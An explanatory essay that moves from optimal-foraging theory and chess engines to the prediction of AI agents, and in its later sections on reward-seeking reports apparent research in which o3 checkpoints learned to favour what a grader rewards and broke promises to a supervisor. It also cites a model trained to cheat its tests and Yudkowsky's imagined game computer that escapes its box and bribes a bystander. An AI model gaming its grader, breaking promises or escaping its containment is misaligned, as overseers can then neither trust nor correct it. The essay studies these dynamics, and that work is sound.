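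In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024), six pigeons faced a two-way choice and two patch tasks, one in which staying led to the larger reward and one in which it led to the smaller. They took the smaller reward in the two-way choice but tended to stay in both patch tasks, even when staying took more effort or both delays were equal. A researcher who ran only the patch task in which staying led to the larger reward would have concluded that patches make pigeons patient.

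Gomes-Ng and colleagues suspect that the pigeons stayed partly because pecking the "stay" key turned on a light that signaled food, while pecking "leave" turned on a light that never did. They also point out that blue jays hide food in many places, which may make them more inclined than pigeons to move on. That inclination would have looked like patience in the task where leaving led to the larger meal.

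Carter and colleagues found that people, too, chose better in a patch task than in a two-way choice. So how a choice is set up can matter a good deal even when the payoffs don't change, although nobody has established which rule or rules produce the difference.

### Going by the last journey

The marginal value theorem assumes that a forager knows the average journey between patches. If journeys vary unpredictably, the forager should stay equally long in identical patches, however far it has just flown. In two experiments that Nonacs lists, starlings stayed longer after a long journey than after a short one, and pigeons also responded to the last journey instead of the average. But in a later starling experiment that also varied the journeys, 11 of 12 birds behaved as the theorem predicts.

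A forager that goes by its last journey can still eat nearly as much as possible. In the earlier example, a forager gains 10√*t* units in *t* minutes and does best by staying as long as the average journey. If journeys of 4 and 9 minutes are equally common, the best stay is always 6.5 minutes. A bird that goes by its last journey stays 4 minutes after a short one and 9 after a long one, and loses only about 2 percent of its intake. Its average stay is 6.5 minutes, as the theorem predicts, but each visit is almost 40 percent shorter or longer than predicted. An ecologist can therefore ignore how the bird decides when estimating how much it eats, but not when predicting when it will leave a particular bush.

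The rule might even be an advantage where short journeys tend to follow short ones, as they would in a dense part of a wood, because the length of the last journey would then help predict the length of the next.

A rule of thumb can look odd in an experiment because it suits conditions the experiment leaves out. Stephens describes blue jays that could feed at a rich patch, which stopped after a fixed number of prey, or at a poorer patch that never ran out. Each treatment fixed the number at 3, 6 or 9, and a bird might face the same number for two months. The best policy was to count the prey and leave the rich patch after the last one. The jays seemed to combine counting with waiting to see whether more would come. Waiting wasted a little time in the experiment, but a jay that only counted would miss the extra food if the patch ever became richer.

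### Evolutionary traps

A rule of thumb can also lead an animal to disaster. In an *evolutionary trap*, a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones, usually because people have changed the environment.

Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. For most of their history, a surface that reflected such light was almost certainly water, but dry asphalt reflects it too. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics described mayflies that swarmed, mated and laid their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. The darker and smoother the asphalt, the more strongly it polarizes light and the more mayflies it attracts.

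Newly hatched sea turtles have a similar problem. They usually emerge at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. On a beach with street lamps or hotels behind it, they may crawl inland and die of exhaustion or be run over.

An optimality model would predict that mayflies lay their eggs in water and that turtle hatchlings head for the sea. Both predictions are right in most places where these animals have lived. They fail beside a road or a hotel, even though the ecologist is right about what benefits the animal and what it can physically do. Someone who knows the rule the animal follows can predict these failures, including which roads will attract the most mayflies.

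*Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues more generally that ecologists can't ignore the cognitive mechanisms behind decisions, because natural environments present too many combinations of circumstances for any animal to have a ready-made best response to each. The paper makes an exception for situations that recur in much the same form, where a simple fixed rule can work, such as a fish's startle response to danger.

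That suggests an ecologist can safely leave out how an animal thinks when its surroundings resemble those in which selection shaped its rules. The resemblance has to be in the cues the animal uses, which may not be the features a person would notice. A road looks nothing like a river to us, and the jays' two tasks looked equivalent to anyone who calculated the payoffs. The survival of an animal's ancestors is some evidence that its rules work in its ordinary habitat. In a new habitat, an ecologist needs to know something about how the animal decides before she can judge whether it is safe to leave that out.

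## A chess engine, and what competence alone tells us

Ecologists can work out a forager's best choice themselves, but nobody can do this for a modern chess program. Its constraints are the rules of chess and its goal is to win. A person who knows both still can't predict its next move, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

Vinge's principle is that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's exact moves. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital applies the principle only to people working without a machine, in cases where perfect play is out of reach. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could find its next move by running the copy, but the copy would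 then be choosing the move for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk who wrote much of Arbital, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same example. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the more powerful we think a program is, the less sure we are of its next move, but the more sure we are that it will win. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would steer toward positions it rated highly, because they had written it to do so.

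You can know how a chess game will end without knowing which moves will lead there. Yudkowsky explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which one it will choose, you can give each of them 5 percent. RandomBlue picks each move at random using your probabilities. On every turn, you have the same expectations about where Deep Blue and RandomBlue will move, but a beginner could beat RandomBlue because it is moving at random.

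A better forecaster has the same problem. Suppose your list puts only 5 percent probability on moves that look like game-losing blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will still make at least one of them about 87 percent of the time. Deep Blue won't lose this way, even though you gave it the same 5 percent. If it plays a move that looks terrible to you, the move is probably good and you have missed the reason. A surprising move should therefore make you expect a worse result for yourself if Deep Blue played it, but a quicker win if RandomBlue did.

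Someone who could calculate without limit could work out Deep Blue's moves and, from them, the result of the game. The rest of us have to predict the result from Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it. Like a point prediction, this kind of forecast needs a currency, but it predicts only the outcome, not the actions that lead to it.

Yudkowsky thinks competence can tell us something even when we don't know the currency. If we found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, the most reliable predictions about foragers held under many different assumptions. But someone living next to the machine would mostly want to know what the electricity was for.

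### Turning past results into a forecast

Chess players have long forecast results without forecasting moves. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the *expected score*, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. In ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, from the Irish Chess Union, the formula amounts to

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If *D* is 400, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should collect about 9 points from 10 games. With a gap of 200 points the figure is 0.76, and with 800 it is 0.99. The international chess federation uses a table based on a slightly different curve, and FIDE (2023) gives 0.92 for a gap of 400.

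After each event, the player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. The calculation is based on the player's results and doesn't use any chess positions. It works because players usually perform about as well next month as they did last month, at the same game and under similar conditions.

### What a missing piece is worth

Players can change the conditions by playing at *material odds*, where the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. This tightens a constraint on the stronger player by a known amount, much as an ecologist might lengthen a bird's journey between patches. Masters once gave odds to amateurs who played for money, but now they mostly receive odds from engines such as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose developers run "odds bots" on the website Lichess.

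| Date | Engine and opponent | Engine plays without | Opponent's time | Score for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Komodo, David Smerdon | a knight | rapid | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | Leela, David Navara | a knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela, Awonder Liang | a knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Leela, Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 4½–3½ |
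| July 2025 | Leela, Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | Leela, players averaging 2166 | a rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Leela, Jeffery Xiong | its queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 20–14 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters, and an extra knight was once easily enough for them to beat the engine. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recalls that he blundered the extra piece back in the first game and that Komodo then "completely crushed" him, but he won the match easily. Navara also won comfortably four years later.

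Nine months after that, Liang lost badly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes him and Navara as almost identically rated. The developers had meanwhile replaced Leela's ordinary neural network with one specialized for odds games. Concluding from the Navara match that a knight makes up for the difference between Leela and a top grandmaster would have been wrong within the year, even though the handicap hadn't changed. The first network was already very strong at ordinary chess, so its results there were a poor guide to how well a Leela bot could play without a knight.

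Benjamin did better than Liang because he had time to think. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, reported the result in a forum post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five against a bot that took about a second per move. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine fast games against the same bot and scored half a point.

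The rook-odds games give a rough measure of how much the extra time matters. In Jerusalem on November 29, 2025, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 without a rook, or 71 percent. By the rating formula, that is the expected score of a player rated 2321 against opponents averaging 2166. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed at 2909 with the same handicap. In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had about 24 times as long to think as the grandmasters did. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the effect of the longer games at about 600 points, though many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. The article also estimates that in long games, knight odds make a fair match for a player rated about 2600 and rook odds for one rated about 2400. By these estimates, the opponent's extra time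 affects Leela's performance more than the 200-point difference between giving up a knight and giving up a rook.

Nakamura's experience was similar. He lost a fast match 14–2 at knight odds. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger rook handicap to help him more than it did.

A rook is a decisive advantage in theory, so an opponent who never made a mistake would beat Leela every time. But nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as judged by another engine, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. How many games Leela wins therefore depends on its opponents' mistakes, and it is very good at creating positions in which people make them.

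In fast games, an extra queen is not always enough to beat a strong chess engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. In the games with an extra second per move, only Xiong came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. The runner-up scored 25–32. The extra second helped so much because beating the bot usually took more than 70 moves.

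The developers could also predict some of Leela's behavior from how it evaluates games. It assumes its opponent is strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so if the opening goes badly it will often allow a draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on, so Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players, at 2417, than against the whole field. That figure rests on only 17 games, but Leela Chess Zero calls the pattern normal for the bots. A single rating apparently doesn't quite describe Leela's performance against all opponents.

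### Closed games and the open world

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can force at least a draw, so even the most intelligent opponent can't beat them. This is a bound, like the one from the animal's 10-hour feeding day, and people can be sure of it because they can check all of the game's few thousand positions. Chess has far too many positions for that, but its rules still fix the feasible set. For example, White has exactly 20 possible first moves, regardless of the player's skill.

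Arbital uses the term *cognitively uncontainable* for an agent whose possible strategies we can't all hold in mind. Such an agent need not be smarter than we are. It may just search among options that people rarely consider, which Yudkowsky thinks explains most stories about programs doing surprising things. Even the tic-tac-toe bound holds only if the player can do nothing except make moves in the game, and a computer that plays it is also a physical object. Yudkowsky imagines one that makes a radio out of its own transistors, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. It is hard to see how Leela could do anything like this, because its search considers only legal chess moves, but that limit comes from how people built Leela rather than from the rules of chess.

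In the open world, nobody can write out the feasible set, because it depends on facts that people may not have discovered. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces would make sense to him, but a drawing of an air conditioner would not, even if he studied it. From the methods he knew, he might reasonably have concluded that no house could be colder than the coldest water and air around it, but an air conditioner can make one colder. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can win with options that we wouldn't recognize as solutions even if we saw them in advance.

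### Predicting players who stop thinking too soon

A weaker player is easier to predict, and in 2024 Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas showed how a limit on computation can help. SciTechDaily reported that researchers had usually modeled imperfect players by adding random errors, such as by assuming that someone picks the right move 95 percent of the time. Jacob and his colleagues instead assumed that a player plans sensibly but stops after a while, and called the amount of planning the player's *inference budget*.

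The method runs a planning algorithm on a problem and records which choice it ranks highest after each step. Suppose a chess algorithm ranks one move highest after 10 steps, another after 100 and a third after 1,000. If a player's earlier moves mostly matched the algorithm's choices at around 100 steps, the method predicts the move ranked highest after 100. In games between people, it predicted moves at least as well as a popular alternative, and it estimated that stronger players planned for more steps.

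The researchers estimated the constraint from behavior, as Belovsky did with the moose's feeding time, but they used it to predict different behavior, so the test is fair. The approach still requires an algorithm that plans at least as well as the player. If the player plans further ahead than the algorithm ever does, none of the algorithm's steps will match the player's best moves.

### A competent agent in a new environment

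Ratings describe a player who keeps playing the same game, but people who deploy AI systems often want to know what a system will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much people can infer about this from the system's behavior in a familiar environment. Their reasoning isn't specific to computers, and they begin with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

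They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a set of causal relationships that determine what it expects to follow from each decision. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected *utility*, their term for the currency, which observers can measure. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct in the familiar environment. This is their definition of competence, and they think it may be a reasonable assumption for a system that learned there by reinforcement learning. They also assume that observers have seen the effects of every decision in that environment. As with a foraging bird, the agent's choices only have to fit a world model, and the agent need not contain anything that looks like one.

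Observers therefore know what the agent wants and everything it has learned about the old environment. But they don't know which world model it has, because several models can make the same predictions about the old environment and different predictions about a new one.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody can observe. Types 1 and 4 already have a certain blood pressure. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them that blood pressure. The table shows who recovers on A and on B, without the drug and then with it, according to two world models the AI might have.

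| Patient type | Has this blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug: A / B | With the drug, model 1: A / B | With the drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 4 | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 2 | no | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 5 | no | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | 40% | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

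Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Without the drug, the AI should prescribe B, since 60 percent of patients recover on it compared with 40 percent on A. With the drug, an AI that has model 1 will still prescribe B, but one that has model 2 will switch to A. Observers who know its goal and have flawless records of its past can't tell whether it will switch.

They can still work out how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment to the other. Let the *preference gap* be the share of patients the AI expects to recover on B minus the share it expects to recover on A. The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent who already have the blood pressure. All of them recover on B and half of them on A, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. The AI might expect all of the other 60 percent to recover on A and none on B, or the reverse, or anything in between. The gap therefore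 lies between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = +80 points. Because this range includes zero, they can't rule out either treatment.

### When the range decides the choice

The answer changes if the familiar patients are more like the new ones. Suppose there are more patients who already have the blood pressure, but still all of them recover on B and half recover on A.

| Familiar patients who already have the blood pressure | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap | What the AI will prescribe |
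|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −40 points | +80 points | A or B |
| 60% | −10 points | +70 points | A or B |
| 80% | +20 points | +60 points | B |
| 100% | +50 points | +50 points | B |

At 80 percent, B's known lead is 40 points and the unknown patients can take back at most 20. Every world model that fits the records now favors B, so observers can predict the choice without knowing which one the AI has. The switch comes at two-thirds. In general, for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a grounded AI is certain to reject A in favor of B if

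*P*_B(blood pressure and recovery) − *P*_A(blood pressure and recovery) > 1 − *P*_A(blood pressure),

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the proportions seen in the familiar environment among patients on A and on B. The left side is B's known lead and the right side is the share of patients about whom the records are silent. Even if B had cured every patient with this blood pressure and A none, more than half of the familiar patients would need to have it before anyone could rule out A.

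Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. If it fails for every alternative to a decision, they can construct two world models that both fit the records, but the decision is worse in only one of them. A cleverer analysis of the same records therefore could not show whether the decision is worse.

They call an agent *weakly predictable* if observers can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With ten, observers might be able to rule out only the dangerous one, which could be all a hospital needs to know. But the AI can still prescribe A, and it may do so if observers are wrong about its goals or competence.

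### When every choice stays open

In the example, everyone knows what the drug does. Suppose instead that the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure will be different at the new hospital, but neither it nor the observers know how. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. The preference gap could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, the same range as if nobody had ever watched the AI.

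A little information about the change helps, but it may not be enough. In one version, the AI moves to an older population where, for unknown reasons, 90 percent of patients have the blood pressure in question. For a patient who has it, the calculated range is −55 to +100 points, so either treatment remains possible.

Observers can narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments, especially ones where someone has already changed some of the same variables. Assumptions about causes also help. Suppose the observers knew that nothing else influenced both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI believed this too. The patients who already had the blood pressure would then be a fair sample of how everyone who gets it recovers, and the AI would certainly choose B.

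Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar patients can be slightly wrong (Bellot and colleagues allow a total error of 0.1), the original range of −40 to +80 points grows to about −55 to +88. If the AI doesn't reliably notice small differences in utility, the prediction holds only when B's guaranteed lead exceeds the smallest difference the AI does notice. In the 80 percent case the guaranteed lead is 20 points, so the prediction fails for an AI that overlooks differences of 25 points.

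Having the right currency matters even more. The AI may have learned to pursue something that usually accompanied recovery during training, such as a good laboratory result. If nobody knows how the two are related, the range is again −100 to +100 points. Bellot and colleagues work through a case in which the AI counts at least 90 percent of real recoveries as successes, which gives −64 to +82 points. But this assumption could never settle the choice, even with far more patients like the new ones, because the AI might also count every failure on A as a success, so observers need to limit both kinds of error. In the 80 percent case, if the AI also counts at most 10 percent of failures as successes, B keeps a guaranteed lead of 8 points. Whether observers can know what a system has learned to pursue depends on how people trained it.

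Even in the familiar environment, observers cannot answer some questions about the AI's beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can never establish from behavior alone that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are even close to fair.

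The medical example also shows a limit to Yudkowsky's point about results. A chess player's past wins are good evidence of future wins because the rules stay the same. Suppose the AI has model 2, but patients respond to the drug as in model 1. It will prescribe A and expect 80 percent to recover, but only 20 percent will. Like the mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt, the AI was competent in the environment that shaped it. Observers who relied on that competence would have been wrong about both its choice and the result.

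## Agents trained by reward: simulated foragers and a reasoning model

Observers could predict what the medical AI would prescribe only if they knew what it had learned to pursue. Reward shapes a program trained by reinforcement learning as natural selection shapes animals, but the program may still learn to pursue something other than reward.

### Twelve foragers in a simulated field

The patch problem is a convenient starting point because the best behavior is already known. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 neural networks to forage in a flat simulated world 32 meters across, with two patches. An agent earned nothing outside the patches. Inside one, it earned a reward at every step, starting at 1/30 of a point and shrinking by about 1 percent per step. Entering one patch instantly refilled the other.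 Each patch darkened from white to black as it ran down, so an agent could see how much was left.

Each agent trained for 120 million steps, with the distance to the patches varying from 5 to 12 meters. The researchers wrote both the reward and the rules of the simulated world, so they knew the constraints and the intended currency far better than a field ecologist could.

As the theorem predicts, the agents stayed longer when patches were farther apart, by about 10 steps for every extra meter. On average they left a patch after 122 steps and then travelled for 58. But they overstayed by an average of 15.8 steps, as most animals do. Predators and hunger can't explain this, because the simulation had neither.

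The true overstay was probably somewhat larger. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time from the average reward each agent actually earned, but an agent that overstays earns less than it could, which makes the calculated time too late. In the earlier square-root patch with a 4-minute journey, a forager that stays 16 minutes averages 2 units a minute. The patch's yield falls to 2 units a minute at 6.25 minutes, so this method would give 6.25 minutes as the best stay instead of the correct 4.

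### Discounting as a hidden part of the currency

The theorem assumes that a forager maximizes its long-run average reward, but the training procedure, like most reinforcement learning, maximized *discounted* reward. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Engineers do this partly because it makes learning easier.

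A forager that leaves a patch gives up reward now for a better patch later, so discounting makes leaving less attractive. Let *V* be the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch after a journey of τ steps. If the agent leaves now, its prospects are worth γ^τ*V*. If it stays for one more step, it earns the patch's current reward *r* but delays everything else by a step, which makes its prospects worth *r* + γ·γ^τ*V*. It should therefore leave when *r* falls to

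(1 − γ)γ^τ*V*.

As γ approaches 1, this threshold approaches the average reward per step, and the rule becomes the marginal value theorem. The next table applies the rule to patches like those in the experiment, with a 60-step journey and illustrative values of γ.

| γ | Present value of 1 point, 60 steps away | Best stay | Share of the highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.00 | 93 steps | 100% |
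| 0.999 | 0.94 | 95 steps | almost 100% |
| 0.995 | 0.74 | 105 steps | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 121 steps | 98.0% |

A discount of 1 percent per step lengthens the best stay by almost a third but lowers the agent's average reward by only 2 percent, so the discount would be hard to notice from the agents' scores alone.

When Wispinski and colleagues accounted for how much each agent discounted future reward, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero. They had also trained the agents in four groups with different discounts, and the groups that valued the future more came closer to the original theorem's predictions. The researchers could change the currency the agents maximized and see whether behavior changed with it, which ecologists cannot do with animals.

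The corrected fit is less exact than the average suggests, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agents still stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 meters away and left too early at 12 meters. They adjusted to distance in the right direction, but not by enough.

Discounting may also explain some overstaying in people. Wispinski and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people and monkeys overstayed, but by much less once researchers allowed for discounting or for attitudes to risk. People gathering wild mushrooms, however, stayed about as long as the undiscounted theorem predicts. A simulated agent's discount is written in its training script, but researchers have to infer a person's from behavior, which raises the same risk of circularity that Belovsky faced with his moose.

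The researchers also found that activity in some units of one agent's network rose faster before early departures than before late ones, much as it does in the brains of monkeys on a similar task. When journeys get longer, the monkeys' neural activity rises more slowly and also has to rise further before they leave. The agent's activity had to rise further too, but it did not rise more slowly. The theorem can predict the longer stays that both mechanisms produce, but it cannot distinguish the mechanisms.

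### The same reward, different foragers

Knowing the reward doesn't help much to predict an agent's behavior if training fails. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave three learning methods the same two-patch task in a simpler, two-dimensional world. DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and practices on those predictions. PPO and R2D2 learn by trial and error without a world model.

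DreamerV2's stays were close to the theorem's predictions at all four distances, though usually somewhat too long. PPO stayed much too long at every distance, and it stayed longest where the patches were closest together, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

Discounting can't explain much of the overstaying because the journeys were short. At one square per step, the longest journey took 9 steps, and DreamerV2's discount of 0.995 would lengthen the best stay by less than 2 steps, from about 40 to 41.

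Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximization alone, produces efficient foraging. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. They didn't tune any of the three methods and trained them for only 1.5 million steps. Wispinski's agents had no separate world model either, and they learned to forage well with 80 times as much practice, though in a different environment. The comparison does show that an optimality model applies to trained agents only if training has worked, just as it applies to animals only if natural selection has had enough time.

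Even when an agent forages successfully, researchers can't be quite certain what currency it maximizes. In both experiments, the patches darkened exactly in step with the falling reward, so an agent that had learned to seek bright patches would have behaved just like one that sought reward. Researchers could tell them apart only by changing the colors.

This kind of confusion does happen. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

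### A reasoning model and its grader

For language models, the confusion can involve the reward process itself. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

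The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this, because the model can act on a belief without writing it down. Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester hopes to see.

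They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a Python loop, while users prefer another. A second copy of the same checkpoint learned the reverse. Both versions of the loop are correct, so the model has no other strong reason to switch.

An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preferences. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that EU law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties whose preferences directly conflict avoids this problem.

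The measure is the difference between the two copies. If *f* is one of the coding styles, then

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the rival doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the rival wants *f* and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses the style in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that favored the rival.

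Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from the early o3 checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to every authority it read about.

In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete its task. The fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives how often the model broke the promise.

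| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The two late copies had the same task, the same tools and presumably much the same abilities, so no one could have predicted from their constraints which of them would usually keep its promises.

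The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behavior. Its behavior changed a great deal when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests. On one coding style, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

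These results are fairly strong evidence about the o3 checkpoints on tasks of this kind. They are weaker evidence about the o3 that the public used, which had also had safety training. The invented documents may also have favored the grader in a way the researchers didn't notice. The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

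### How an unrewarded trait can spread

A grader scores a model's behavior, not its motives, so it isn't obvious why training would make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, treats this as a question about selection. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

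Evolutionary biologists have a similar tool in the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

Here *z* is 1 if an individual has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with the trait tend to leave more copies. The full equation has a second term for changes during copying, such as mutations.

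Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and writes long comments in half of them. Of the 50 attempts with long comments, 30 succeed, and of the other 50, 20 succeed. The grader ignores comments, but training counts each success twice and each failure once. The attempts with long comments therefore have a weight of 80 out of 150, so their share rises from 50 to 53.3 percent. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average weight of 1.5 is 3.3 percentage points.

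If 25 attempts had succeeded in each group, the covariance would have been zero and the share would have stayed at 50 percent. A trait can therefore persist without being rewarded, and it can spread if it tends to accompany something that is rewarded. Geneticists call this kind of spread hitchhiking.

The hitchhiking study showed this in a small artificial system. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers gave the actions a second trait that was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, even though the reward rule was the same. If no action had the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

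### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

A much cruder calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose each environment has a trick that earns full reward only there, while a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, earns full reward everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 1, and the general strategy starts with a weight of 0.001. Training lasts 1,000 episodes, divided equally among the environments. Each episode raises the weights of that environment's trick and the general strategy by 1 percent each.

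| Number of environments | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,959 | 21 |
| 2 | 145 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |

The general strategy never catches up when there is only one environment, but it wins when there are four or more, because each trick gets only a fraction of the practice while the general strategy benefits from all of it. The rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in its own model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at first.

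The result depends on how well learning carries over from one environment to another. If each episode raised the general strategy's weight by only half a percent, the strategy would end with a weight of 0.15 and lose to the tricks, however many environments there were. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes the general point that reward-seeking is the easier solution only if it transfers better than the model can learn local skills. The prediction gives only a direction, and a numerical prediction would require measuring that transfer.

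If the prediction is correct, developers would have trouble training out reward-seeking by varying the environment. The usual way to stop an agent from running right instead of seeking the coin is to put the coin in different places, so that running right earns less. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants loses nothing in the new environments, and the added variety may even help it.

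### Training and natural selection

The analogy with evolution is useful, but natural selection and training can favor different behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors a high average reward, usually discounted, within each episode, whereas natural selection favors families that keep growing over many generations.

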